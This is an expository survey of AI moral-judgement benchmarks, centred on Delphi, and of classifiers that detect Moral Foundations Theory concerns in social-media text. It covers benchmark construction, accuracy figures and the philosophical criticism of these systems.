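A benchmark compares a model's answers with correct ones, known as the ground truth. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that researchers are not entitled to assume a ground truth for morality. A benchmark for ethical correctness makes sense only if there are moral facts and we can know them. Moral realists believe that such facts exist, but other philosophers hold that moral claims express attitudes, or that they are all false. Researchers who treat their labels as correct answers take a side in this dispute, usually without defending it. Their benchmarks actually measure agreement with a certain group of people.

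LaCroix and Luccioni consider the objection that a moral benchmark may not need moral facts, since we can test whether a program recognises pictures of unicorns even though unicorns don't exist. They reply that the pictures exist and people agree on what counts as a unicorn. The moral equivalent would be a benchmark of social conventions, which they accept is possible as long as nobody presents the result as a measure of how ethical a model is.

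Their main example is a collection of public votes on whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Philosophers designed dilemmas of this kind to have no agreed answer, whereas ETHICS leaves out cases that people dispute. In the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly publication on AI safety research, Rohin Shah describes its contents as "uncontroversial applications of normative principles". Utilitarians and their opponents can agree that it is wrong to tell a crying baby that you hate her, even if for different reasons. The annotators lived in English-speaking countries, but the answers Hendrycks and colleagues collected from people in India matched the labels 93.9 per cent of the time.

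This reply works for a modest use of the benchmark. Whatever the nature of moral facts, most people would want to know if a model approves of clearly cruel acts. But the reply doesn't show that agreement makes a judgement correct. Takeshita and Rzepka say of their own labels that, even if the agreement of a whole society settled what is right, three or four annotators could not establish it. A classifier that matched the Indian annotators perfectly would score about 94 per cent, slightly below GPT-4.1's 96, so at this level a higher score may just reflect a closer fit to the original annotators.

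### What removing disputed items does to a score

A score on ETHICS applies only to cases on which the annotators agreed. Real moral questions include many that the annotators would have disputed, so a classifier that is 96 per cent accurate on the benchmark may be less accurate on real questions. If 70 of 100 questions were clear and the classifier matched the majority on 96 per cent of those and 60 per cent of the rest, its overall accuracy would be about 85 per cent. On the disputed questions, accuracy would measure only how often the classifier agreed with the majority.

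In JETHICS, the selection hides much of the disagreement between annotators. Their agreement was measured with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.74 for commonsense morality but only 0.18 for the utilitarian part, where people judged which of two situations was better for someone's well-being. GPT-4o still scored 93.4 per cent on the utilitarian part, almost as high as on commonsense morality, because the researchers had already excluded the comparisons on which annotators were split.

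Requiring agreement from a small panel doesn't remove all disputed cases. If 60 per cent of people accept an act and 40 per cent reject it, at least four of five randomly chosen annotators will still agree about 42 per cent of the time. In roughly a fifth of those cases, they will agree on the minority view. The rule for Reddit posts is much stricter because it requires nearly all voters to agree.

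The selection also means that a classifier isn't trained on cases people disagree about. The case of the farmer who shoots a stranger at night, where only 59 per cent chose the most common answer, would usually fail the four-out-of-five rule. A classifier trained on ETHICS still has to give such a case a probability, but it has seen no labels indicating that 0.5 would be a good answer.

Models do much worse when the test includes disputed cases. Thomas and colleagues also tested their four models on Scruples, a collection of posts from the same Reddit forum that isn't limited to near-unanimous verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with 66 per cent, and the other three scored about 60. Part of the drop from over 90 per cent is because Scruples has five possible verdicts, including that everybody or nobody is at fault. The posts are also longer than the ETHICS scenarios, and the voters often disagreed.

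## Delphi: 1.7 million judgements in one model

In October 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, a model named after the Greek oracle. They trained it on about a hundred times as many moral examples as the commonsense part of ETHICS contains. A user types in a situation, such as "ignoring a phone call", and Delphi writes a short verdict, such as "It's rude". *Delphi* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes how they built the model. The researchers also put it on a public website, and its answers there started a dispute about whether anyone should build such a model.

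### Where the judgements come from

Delphi's training data are known as the Commonsense Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues did not collect new judgements for it. They combined existing datasets and rewrote the contents as questions and answers. Four datasets supply nearly everything:

| Source | What people wrote or judged | Examples in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb, such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am" | 1,449,134 |
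| Moral Stories | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Whether online posts are offensive or lewd | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Short everyday scenarios | 20,948 |

Another 28,296 examples come from Scruples and compare two actions.

For Social Chemistry, crowdworkers read about 104,000 situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of simple stories. They wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about these situations, each with an action and a judgement. The Norm Bank contains about five examples for every rule. One rule can appear as a bare action ("change plans if there's a good reason"), as a question, with the original situation attached, and as a statement to agree or disagree with. Moral Stories takes its norms from Social Chemistry. Each story provides two actions and each action appears in six forms, so the 144,000 examples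 come from about 12,000 stories.

The figure of 1.7 million is the number of training examples, not of separate judgements. Repeating a judgement in several forms teaches the model that a question and a statement about the same act need the same answer, but it adds no new opinions. In addition, 87 per cent of the examples derive from a single dataset.

The examples have three formats. In the free-form format, the answer is a class (positive, negative or "discretionary", meaning up to the person) and a few words of text. In the yes/no format, the model agrees or disagrees with a statement. To create statements to disagree with, a program reversed the judgements in the rules of thumb. For example, it turned "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" into "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend", with the answer "No, it's ok". In the relative format, the model picks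 the more acceptable of two actions.

### Training a model to write its verdict

Delphi is based on T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters that treats every task as turning one piece of text into another. Some of the same researchers had already fine-tuned T5 on tests of everyday knowledge, and Jiang and colleagues trained the resulting model, UNICORN, on the Norm Bank for about 72 hours. For a situation s and the answer j from the Norm Bank, training makes the answer more probable by minimising

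L = −Σ log p(j | s), where p(j | s) = p(j₁ | s) × p(j₂ | s, j₁) × …

The sum runs over all the examples, and j₁, j₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer. Each token's probability depends on the situation and on the tokens already written.

The Moral Choice Machine and MoralDirection leave the encoder unchanged and compute a verdict from a text's position in the embedding space, whereas training on the Norm Bank changes the representation. If "mowing the lawn late at night" and "mowing the lawn during the daytime" start out close together, the labels push the model to separate them. The ETHICS classifiers also reshape their embeddings, but they output a single number. Delphi outputs its verdict as text, so it can distinguish between what is rude, dangerous or merely unusual.

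Generated text provides no moral score for ranking actions, and it can contradict the class that Delphi assigns. For example, the 2021 paper lists a negative class and the text "It's expected" for wearing pyjamas to a pyjama party.

### How accurate the verdicts are

Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in July 2022. These are its figures for classification accuracy, with GPT-3, which dates from 2020, for comparison:

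| Model | Free-form, three classes | Free-form, negative or not | Yes/no statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 80.4% | 93.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-3, 30 sample answers | 49.9% | 68.9% | 82.2% |
| GPT-3, no sample answers | 41.7% | 52.3% | 68.1% |
| Always the most common answer | 40.6% | 66.1% | 50.0% |

The second column treats "positive" and "discretionary" as the same class. About two-thirds of Delphi's errors in the first column come from confusing these two, such as whether eating apples is good or just allowed. Delphi is much better at identifying actions people condemn than at separating actions they praise from those they are indifferent to. MoralDirection had a similar weakness with approved actions.

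Delphi's best-known result, an accuracy of 92.8 per cent, measures how often crowdworkers found its written answers plausible. They judged its answers to 1,000 examples, and the majority accepted 91.2 per cent of the free-form answers and 94.3 per cent of the yes/no answers, which average to 92.8. The researchers compare this with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3 without sample answers, but that figure is the average of GPT-3's two-class accuracies in the table, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

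Delphi's lead over GPT-3 with 30 sample answers is also smaller when people judge the results. It was 15.8 points when a program compared the free-form texts with the Norm Bank's labels, and 7.3 points when people judged plausibility. Part of Delphi's advantage therefore comes from having learned how these datasets label things.

The same pattern appears in the 2021 paper's test of 2,160 harder questions from crowdworkers and early users. Delphi's text answers matched the answer key 82.2 per cent of the time and GPT-3's 68.4 per cent, but people accepted 80.6 per cent of Delphi's answers and 75.8 per cent of GPT-3's. The researchers made the key by taking Delphi's answers, keeping those that crowdworkers accepted and correcting the rest, so on a question with two defensible answers, the key would usually contain Delphi's.

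Jiang, Hwang and colleagues added two newer models in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). GPT-3.5 scored 79.4 per cent and GPT-4 79.5 per cent, both without sample answers. They conclude that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. But 30 sample answers had raised GPT-3's average classification accuracy from 60 to 76 per cent, and 30 examples mostly show a model what kind of answer is wanted and can't teach it much about morality. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and these comparisons are too old to apply to current models, which score well above 90 per cent on the short scenarios in ETHICS.

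The tests with less training data also suggest that the underlying model had already learned a good deal before this training. A smaller version of T5 reached 86.9 per cent accuracy with 0.1 per cent of the training examples, or roughly 1,400. Using all the examples, a thousand times as many, raised accuracy to 93.2 per cent, which only about halved the errors.

The kind of training example also matters. Jiang and colleagues trained one model on simple actions without context, such as "speaking", and another on a mixture that included actions in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The second model had a seventh as many examples but scored 89.7 per cent, compared with 87.1 per cent for the first.

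### Changing a situation phrase by phrase

The Moral Choice Machine rated harming people as less bad when the victims were described as nice. Delphi copes much better with added details:

| Situation | Delphi's answer |
|---|---|
| Ignoring a phone call from your friend | It's rude |
| Ignoring a phone call from your friend during your working hours | It's ok |
| Ignoring a phone call from your parents | It's rude |
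| Ignoring a phone call from your parents who abandoned you | It's okay |
| Killing a bear to save your child | It's okay |
| Killing a bear to please your child | It's bad |

Valence can't easily explain these answers. Adding the unpleasant word "abandoned" makes the verdict milder, and the verdict on killing the bear is harsher with the pleasant word "please" than with "save".

To test this more systematically, the researchers wrote 259 situations by adding to or changing simple ones. Delphi was right on 88.7 per cent. The 16.1-point lead they report is over GPT-3 with 30 sample answers. GPT-3 did better with three sample answers, at 75.4 per cent, which reduces the lead to 13.3 points. The 2025 version adds that when the context changed, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's, and by the right amount in 74.5 per cent of cases. These are good results, although the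 people who built Delphi also wrote the test, and many of its items are variations on the same few actions.

A story-writing experiment provides more evidence that Delphi's verdicts don't just reflect valence, or how positive a text sounds. GPT-2 proposed several ways to continue a story, and either Delphi or a sentiment classifier, which measures valence, helped choose among them. In one story, a boy called Javier sees other children playing handball. The sentiment version ends with Javier "happy to have made them jealous". In the Delphi version, he asks his parents for permission to join in, and they are proud of him. Over 100 stories, raters scored the Delphi versions higher for care (51.3 compared with 39.3) and fairness (36.3 compared with 28.7). The Delphi versions also scored higher for loyalty and sanctity, but the differences were small enough to be chance. The quality of the language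 was about the same.

Delphi handles quantities and times badly. It rates running a blender as equally rude at 3 a.m. and 3 p.m. When comparing two actions, it ranks eating meat that expired a week ago above eating meat that expired three days ago. Its accuracy across this relative format was only 77.8 per cent, and later versions of the paper move the format to an appendix.

Delphi's accuracy on customs is also patchy. It labels greeting people with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, which Jiang and colleagues count as correct. But it labels eating with the left hand "normal" in India and Sri Lanka, where many people find it offensive.

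### What users found

Visitors to the public website soon found stranger answers. An article from the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as acceptable, and rated it unacceptable only at $15 billion. The magazine Nautilus notes that "becoming a robot" was bad but "becoming a cyborg" was acceptable. Users also got racist and sexist answers, and some that approved of genocide. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and soon afterwards visitors had to tick three boxes accepting its terms before asking a question.

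These examples show that serious errors were easy to provoke but not how common they were, since people shared the worst answers they could find. Jiang and colleagues measured one kind of bias more systematically. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted an error whenever Delphi disagreed with one.

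Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of the statements. The rate was 6.1 per cent for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people, and zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2 per cent. Some of the errors may therefore come from ambiguous wording, because "homeless people have the right to …" can be a moral claim or a description of how the world treats them.

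A low error rate on this test is weak evidence that a model is fair. The correct response to every statement is to agree, so a model that agreed with everything would get a perfect score. The test also can't detect the kind of prejudice users found, where Delphi judged an act differently depending on who performed it.

### Two repairs

The researchers then used questions that users had submitted to the website to improve the model. They selected 78,131 questions, most about gender, race, religion or nationality, and had at least three crowdworkers check each of Delphi's answers. Adding the corrected answers to the training data produced Delphi+, which disagreed with 0.7 per cent of the human-rights statements, compared with 1.3 per cent for Delphi.

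The second repair, DelphiHYBRID, adds explicit rules. Its purpose is to prevent mistakes such as Delphi's neutral verdict on "mass genocide for greater good". It works in four steps:

1. Programs paraphrase the situation and split it into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
2. Delphi judges each version and each part. Ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", supply further judgements. To decide which rules apply, another model infers likely facts about the situation, such as whether someone gets hurt.
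3. A program marks the judgements that can't all be right. A paraphrase, for example, should get the same verdict as the original.
4. An optimisation program looks for the most consistent set of judgements, discards those that don't fit, and derives the final verdict.

The final verdict on the genocide example is negative. DelphiHYBRID improved accuracy by 3.7 per cent on morally extreme questions from the website but lowered it by 2.0 per cent on the Norm Bank. It also lets a reader see which judgements and rules led to a verdict, which is impossible with Delphi alone.

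### Describing or prescribing

The project's main critics are Talat, Blix and colleagues, a group of language researchers and social scientists. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) responded to the first Delphi paper within weeks. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022) extended the criticism to all models that produce moral judgements, which the group calls "unsafe at any accuracy".

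Their central argument is that Delphi sets norms, whatever its makers intended. To call an act wrong is to say that people ought not to do it, so a machine that issues such verdicts prescribes behaviour. Jiang and colleagues reply in the 2022 revision that they only want to describe what people think. They add that deriving what people ought to do from such descriptions would require further arguments, which they don't offer.

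The critics are right about the form of Delphi's answers. "Most of our annotators would call this rude" would be a description, but Delphi's answer is "It's rude", and users can't tell from it that this is a prediction about American crowdworkers. Talat and colleagues go too far, however, in suggesting that a model of this kind can't avoid being normative. The same model could report its prediction as a share of annotators, like an opinion poll. A disclaimer would not be enough when Delphi chooses the sentences of a story or steers a chatbot, because its predictions then determine what happens.

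Delphi's makers also go beyond describing people's moral judgements. In the human-rights test, they count every disagreement as an error, whatever the crowdworkers believed. The 2022 revision says that scientists alone should not choose moral principles, yet the researchers selected ten principles for DelphiHYBRID.

They defend this combination by citing the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 he proposed looking for general principles behind many people's judgements of particular cases. In 1971 he argued that ethics must "work from both ends", with principles also correcting the judgements. This is a reasonable defence of the hybrid system, but it implies that Delphi on its own is incomplete. The parallel with his 1951 proposal is also loose, because Rawls wanted to start from the careful judgements of competent, impartial people, while the Norm Bank contains whatever its crowdworkers wrote.

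### Averages, allergies and accountability

Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral opinions. They recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was nearly right. This works because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. Moral opinions can't be checked this way, and the majority can be wrong, as it was about slavery and, in the critics' view, still is about Roma people in parts of Europe. Societies have corrected such views through argument, but people can't argue with a model that outputs the prevailing opinion.

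Jiang and colleagues agree that the Norm Bank's judgements may be wrong and say they don't endorse them. The objection therefore has little force against using Delphi to predict people's opinions, though it is a strong objection to using Delphi as a moral guide.

Training doesn't strictly average the judgements, because the model can learn that people disagree. Suppose that 60 per cent of the labels for a situation are "It's okay" and 40 per cent are "It's wrong". The loss L is lowest when the model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The disagreement is lost only when the model outputs its most probable answer, which is "It's okay" every time. Showing users the probabilities would address part of the objection.

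The critics also point out that many of the judgements aren't moral. Delphi answers "It's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is a matter of health. It answers "You shouldn't" to Mormons drinking coffee, which is a matter of religious law, and to pregnant women drinking coffee, which is a matter of medical advice. Posts that annotators had marked as lewd were also labelled "bad" in the Norm Bank.

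In the 2025 version, Delphi's makers reply that recent work in psychology finds no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. This is a fair reason to include rude behaviour along with wrongdoing, but not a reason to include allergies. Mixing these topics also makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret, because they don't show how many of the correct answers were about morality.

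Finally, the critics ask who is responsible for a bad verdict. The crowdworkers never saw the question, the model can't be held to account, and the researchers say they are only reporting what others think. The makers have published the code, models and data, which helps other researchers find faults but doesn't give a person affected by a verdict anyone to appeal to. They also write that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to guide everyday decisions.

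Talat and colleagues would rather make AI systems safe the way seat belts make cars safe, without moral reasoning in the machine. That works for hazards that engineers can list in advance, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot that has to answer whatever people ask.

### Whose outlook Delphi learned

Delphi's developers have largely accepted criticism of how they described the people whose judgements it reflects. The 2021 paper described the judgements as diverse and gathered "regardless of age, gender, or sociocultural background". Talat and colleagues found no evidence for this, and noted that the annotators whose backgrounds were known were mostly white and North American. The 2025 version says that the judgements come primarily from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States, and presents Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgements of American participants.

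Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave Delphi standard questionnaires about morality to examine what outlook it had acquired. Delphi is better suited to these than MoralDirection because it was trained partly to agree or disagree with whole statements. Its answers were not always consistent, but they tended to reflect the moral principles associated with the groups that had supplied the labels. This is a success for a model meant to describe those groups, but on a website that answers questions from anyone in the world, it means that users elsewhere receive American opinions without being told so.

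## Sorting text by kind of moral concern

Delphi and MoralDirection place conduct on a scale from bad to good, but their scores don't show why people approve or object. In a debate on immigration, one person may stress equal opportunity and another the survival of a national identity. Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024), in *Morality is Non-Binary*, use this example to argue that programs should identify the moral concerns in a text, here fairness and loyalty, instead of rating it as right or wrong. Like most researchers who attempt this, they rely on Moral Foundations Theory and on posts that people have labelled with its foundations.

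### What the labels mean

The most widely used collection comes from Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*. It has 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, the 2016 US presidential election, MeToo and Hurricane Sandy. At least three trained annotators labelled each tweet, out of a team of 23. They could choose "non-moral" or any of ten labels, which split each foundation into a virtue and a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, purity and degradation. (Purity is another name for sanctity.)

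For a similar corpus from 2022, six trained annotators labelled about 17,900 Reddit comments on US politics, French politics and everyday moral life. For a third collection, several hundred crowdworkers labelled extracts from news articles.

The label "harm" means that a tweet expresses concern about harm, not that anyone did wrong. A tweet condemning a police shooting and a tweet condemning rioters for injuring an officer can both get this label. The split into virtues and vices is closer to a moral judgment, because it records whether the tweet supports or condemns something. But that judgment belongs to the tweet's author, and an annotator can label an accusation "cheating" while thinking it false. A program could therefore predict every label correctly without identifying which acts are acceptable.

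### Training embeddings to group by concern

Park and colleagues wanted to know whether tweets with the same moral concern already have similar embeddings, or whether an encoder has to learn this from labels. They used SimCSE, a sentence encoder based on BERT, and trained it by contrastive learning, which moves the embeddings of some pairs of texts closer together and those of other pairs further apart.

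With labels, each training example has three tweets. If the reference tweet has the labels "harm" and "betrayal", its positive partner is another tweet with the same two labels. In half of the training data, the negative partner has the opposite labels, such as "care" and "loyalty". In the other half, it has labels from other foundations, such as "cheating" and "purity". If h is the embedding of a reference tweet, h⁺ its positive partner and h⁻ its negative one, the loss for tweet i in a batch of N examples is

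loss(i) = −log [ e^(cos(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σ (j = 1 to N) ( e^(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺)/τ) + e^(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ⁻)/τ) ) ]

The fraction is the probability of picking the right partner from all the positive and negative tweets in the batch. The temperature τ, here 0.1, controls how much small differences in similarity affect this probability. Suppose there are only two candidates, and the reference tweet has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the positive one and 0.4 with the negative one. The probability is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁴), or 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If both similarities were 0.6, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69.

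Without labels, each tweet is its own positive partner. The program encodes it twice, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time, so that the two embeddings differ slightly. All the other tweets in the batch are negatives. This trains the encoder to tell tweets apart, but the loss doesn't reward it for grouping them by moral concern. The loss pushes the embeddings of two tweets about harm apart just as it would those of a tweet about harm and one about lunch.

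Park and colleagues then compared every label with every other by averaging the cosine similarities between their tweets. These are approximate averages over their results:

| Pair of tweets | SimCSE unchanged | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same moral label | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Two different virtues, or two different vices | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| One virtue and one vice | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
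| Both non-moral | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Only training with labels produced clear groups. In the unchanged encoder, two tweets about the same concern were barely more similar than two tweets about different virtues. The difference between virtues and vices was slightly larger, which fits the good-bad axis of MoralDirection. Training without labels gave almost the same similarity for every kind of pair. But it started from a different version of SimCSE, so the extra training may not be the only reason.

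A raw similarity score is poor evidence that two texts share a moral concern. A researcher who finds a cosine similarity of 0.25 between two tweets can't tell whether both are about fairness or merely mention the same politician.

The figures for supervised training come from the same tweets used in that training, so they partly reflect how well the encoder fit its training data, but Park and colleagues report similar results on held-out tweets. They also embedded the words in a dictionary of moral terms and grouped them into ten clusters with k-means. If every word gets the most common label in its cluster, 71 per cent of the labels are correct with the supervised encoder, 56 per cent with the unchanged one and 45 per cent with the one trained without labels. The unchanged encoder therefore groups single moral words to some extent, though it hardly groups tweets.

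Some of the similarities also seem to come from shared topics. Care and purity tweets have a similarity of 0.50 after supervised training, although no training pair was meant to bring them together. Park and colleagues found that "god" is common in both, especially in tweets about relief after Hurricane Sandy. Betrayal and subversion tweets have a similarity of 0.51 and share the words "Obama" and "protest". An encoder that has learned to associate protest with subversion could fail on text about other subjects.

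### From Twitter to Reddit

Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models*, fine-tuned BERT on one of the two social media corpora and tested it on both. They report F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged posts that really have the label) with recall R (the share of posts with the label that the model flags):

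F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Label | Twitter to Twitter | Twitter to Reddit | Reddit to Reddit | Reddit to Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Fairness | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Loyalty | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Authority | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Non-moral | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The model trained on tweets rarely detected moral foundations in Reddit comments. It found about 4 per cent of the comments about care, though 77 per cent of the comments it flagged as care were correct. Pooling all the labels into one score hides this failure. The pooled F1 fell only from 0.77 to 0.62, because most comments are non-moral and the model labelled nearly everything non-moral.

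The model may still have been able to recognise care despite such a collapse, because unfamiliar text may just have pushed its probabilities below 0.5. Skórski and Landowska (2025) provide evidence for this explanation in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*. They also tested an encoder, DeBERTa (a newer relative of BERT), on a corpus it wasn't trained on. On Reddit, its AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was about 0.75 to 0.82 across the five foundations, compared with 0.83 to 0.90 for DeBERTa trained on Reddit. Moving the threshold would probably have recovered much of what Naranbat and colleagues' model missed, although it wouldn't have helped Ethic-BERT on the hard ETHICS test.

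### Fine-tuned encoders and prompted models

Skórski and Landowska mainly wanted to compare fine-tuned encoders with large language models that receive only instructions. They conclude that fine-tuning is clearly better. Averaged over the five foundations, their F1 scores are:

| Model | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained on the same corpus | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| DeBERTa, trained on the other corpus | 0.60 | 0.49 |
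| Claude Sonnet 3.7, simple prompt | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, improved prompt | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini, simple prompt | 0.43 | 0.33 |

The large gap is between the prompted models and an encoder trained on the same kind of text. Someone analysing a new kind of text has no such encoder, so the second row is the fairer comparison. Claude's scores are close to those in that row, and on Twitter the improved prompt almost eliminates the difference.

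The way the researchers set thresholds also favours the encoder, DeBERTa. It gives a probability, so they could choose a suitable threshold for each measure, whereas the prompted models only answered "true" or "false". A model's miss rate and recall should add up to 100 per cent, as they do for the prompted models. For DeBERTa on care in the Reddit comments, the miss rate is 15.6 per cent and the recall is 72.0 per cent, so the two figures must come from different thresholds.

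Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, came to the opposite conclusion for new kinds of text. Their results depended heavily on the prompt. When they asked GPT-4o-mini about all five foundations at once, instead of in five separate requests, F1 on Reddit rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. Asking about one foundation at a time but supplying the model's answers for the other four gave a similar improvement. The model apparently uses the other labels as clues, since moral concerns often occur together. They also derived a probability from the model's output, so they could report AUC and avoid the problem of thresholds.

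In *Less Is Moral* (September 2026), Fu and Rizoiu introduced CHARM, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on 30 per cent of the usual Twitter, Reddit and news data, plus a smaller set of tweets in which annotators had marked hate speech and the words that justified each moral label. Its input also includes dictionary-based scores for seven kinds of cooperation, such as helping relatives and respecting property. The table gives AUC for CHARM, the *MoVa* prompt and Mformer, an older set of fine-tuned encoders.

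| Text | Mformer | MoVa prompt | CHARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Reddit comments | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| News | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Debate arguments | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Rules of thumb from Social Chemistry | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Rules about chatbot replies | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Psychologists' vignettes | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Both fine-tuned systems beat the prompt on the first three rows, which cover the kinds of text they were trained on. On the last four rows, which cover new kinds of text, the prompt beats Mformer on all four and CHARM on two. The vignettes are short, clear descriptions of someone violating a foundation, unlike anything in the training posts. A version of CHARM without the extra signals had a lower F1 than Mformer on all four new kinds of text, so CHARM's larger base model doesn't explain its lead over Mformer.

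Even here, the best method depends on the measure. A prompted Qwen model with 32 billion parameters ranked the vignettes less well, with an AUC of 0.88, but gave better yes-or-no answers, with an F1 of 0.79 against 0.69 for the MoVa prompt and 0.67 for CHARM. All the prompted models in these comparisons are from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't establish how current models compare with fine-tuned encoders.

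Fu and Rizoiu built CHARM to study endorsement, meaning who retweets whom. They applied it to tweets about COVID-19 from spring 2020 and trained a classifier to predict which users repeatedly retweeted which authors. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.84 using only the moral concerns in the authors' tweets, and 0.72 using only those of the retweeters. But adding the moral scores to information about users' behaviour, connections and topics raised the AUC only from 0.90 to 0.92, so most of what the moral scores predict can be predicted from the other information.

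### How the same model can miss 65 per cent or 8 per cent

Later in 2025, Skórski and Landowska, in *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), tested Claude Sonnet 4 again on the same two corpora. In the earlier study it had missed most of the tweets about authority, loyalty and sanctity. Now it missed few of them and ranked among the better human annotators. The prompts were not identical, but the main change was in what counted as a correct label. These are its miss rates on Twitter:

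| Foundation | Label counts if any annotator chose it | Label estimated from all annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 25% | 7% |
| Fairness | 32% | 9% |
| Authority | 58% | 15% |
| Loyalty | 68% | 20% |
| Sanctity | 65% | 8% |

In the first column, a tweet is labelled as loyalty if at least one annotator sees loyalty in it. Suppose three annotators each see loyalty by mistake in 10 per cent of the tweets that lack it. If their mistakes are independent, 27 per cent of those tweets get the label (1 − 0.9³). A model that correctly leaves them unlabelled is scored as missing each one. Fine-tuning teaches a model how often to apply the label, as on the virtue part of ETHICS, but a prompted model lacks this information. Part of the "moral gap" is therefore a difference in labelling standards.

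A majority rule has the opposite problem of missing many texts that express a foundation. Skórski and Landowska estimate that annotators overlook, on average, 53 per cent of such texts. If three people each independently notice loyalty 47 per cent of the time, at least two of them will notice it in only about 45 per cent of the tweets that express it.

Their Bayesian method avoids both rules by estimating how reliable each annotator is. For each person j, it estimates the probability θ of giving label y when the true label is k. If π is the overall frequency of label k, the probability that text i really has this label is

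P(true label of i = k) ∝ π(k) × Π (over annotators j) θ(j, k, y given by j)

Suppose loyalty occurs in 20 per cent of tweets, and each annotator marks it in 47 per cent of the tweets where it occurs and 10 per cent of the tweets where it doesn't. If only one of three annotators marks a tweet, the two products are 0.2 × 0.47 × 0.53² = 0.026 if loyalty is present and 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.065 if it is absent, so the probability of loyalty is 0.026 / (0.026 + 0.065), or 29 per cent. The probability is 76 per cent if two annotators mark the tweet and 5 per cent if none do.

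By this standard, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick usually ranked in the top quarter of annotators, though these ranks are coarse, since on Reddit the 100th percentile means beating six annotators. Over all the corpora, the models missed 19 per cent of the texts that expressed a foundation, far fewer than people did, but wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the others, compared with 10 per cent for people. The models did worse at deciding whether a text had any moral content. On Reddit, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick were only at the 14th percentile on this task.

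A deeper problem is that the method includes the model as an extra annotator, so the model's answers help determine the labels used to judge it. In the example, a tweet that one of three people marked has a 29 per cent chance of expressing loyalty. Suppose we add a model that finds 80 per cent of loyalty tweets and wrongly flags 19 per cent of the others. If it also marks the tweet, the probability rises to 63 per cent. The model's answer now looks correct, and the two people who didn't mark the tweet appear to be wrong. Human annotators also influence the labels, but the method gives more weight to annotators it has already rated as reliable. Estimating the labels without the model's answers would remove this advantage.

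### Whether disagreement is error

The Bayesian method assumes that every text has one true label and that annotators who choose a different one are mistaken. This assumption is more plausible for moral foundations than for moral verdicts. Annotators with opposite views of the police can agree that a tweet telling parents to teach their children to obey the law appeals to authority. When annotators disagree about which foundation a tweet appeals to, asking the person who wrote it could sometimes settle the question.

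But many posts are too vague for that. One Reddit commenter asked whether the French president should dispose of "the Algerian dictator" and complained that France had done little to support the uprisings of 2010–2012. No annotator marked any moral foundation in the comment, while Claude marked care, fairness and authority. Skórski and Landowska selected cases like this one, and an independent expert sided with the models in most of them. This suggests that the annotators overlooked some moral content, but one expert's judgment isn't enough to separate reasonable readings from speculation.

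Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, treat disagreement between annotators as something to predict. They fine-tuned BERT on the Twitter corpus to predict each annotator's own label (virtue, vice or absent) instead of a combined one. The model reached an average F1 of 62.6 out of 100 without information about who the annotator was. Adding three numbers per annotator to represent how readily that person chose each label raised the score to 66.8. A version with a separate classifier for each annotator on top of the shared encoder reached 72.8.

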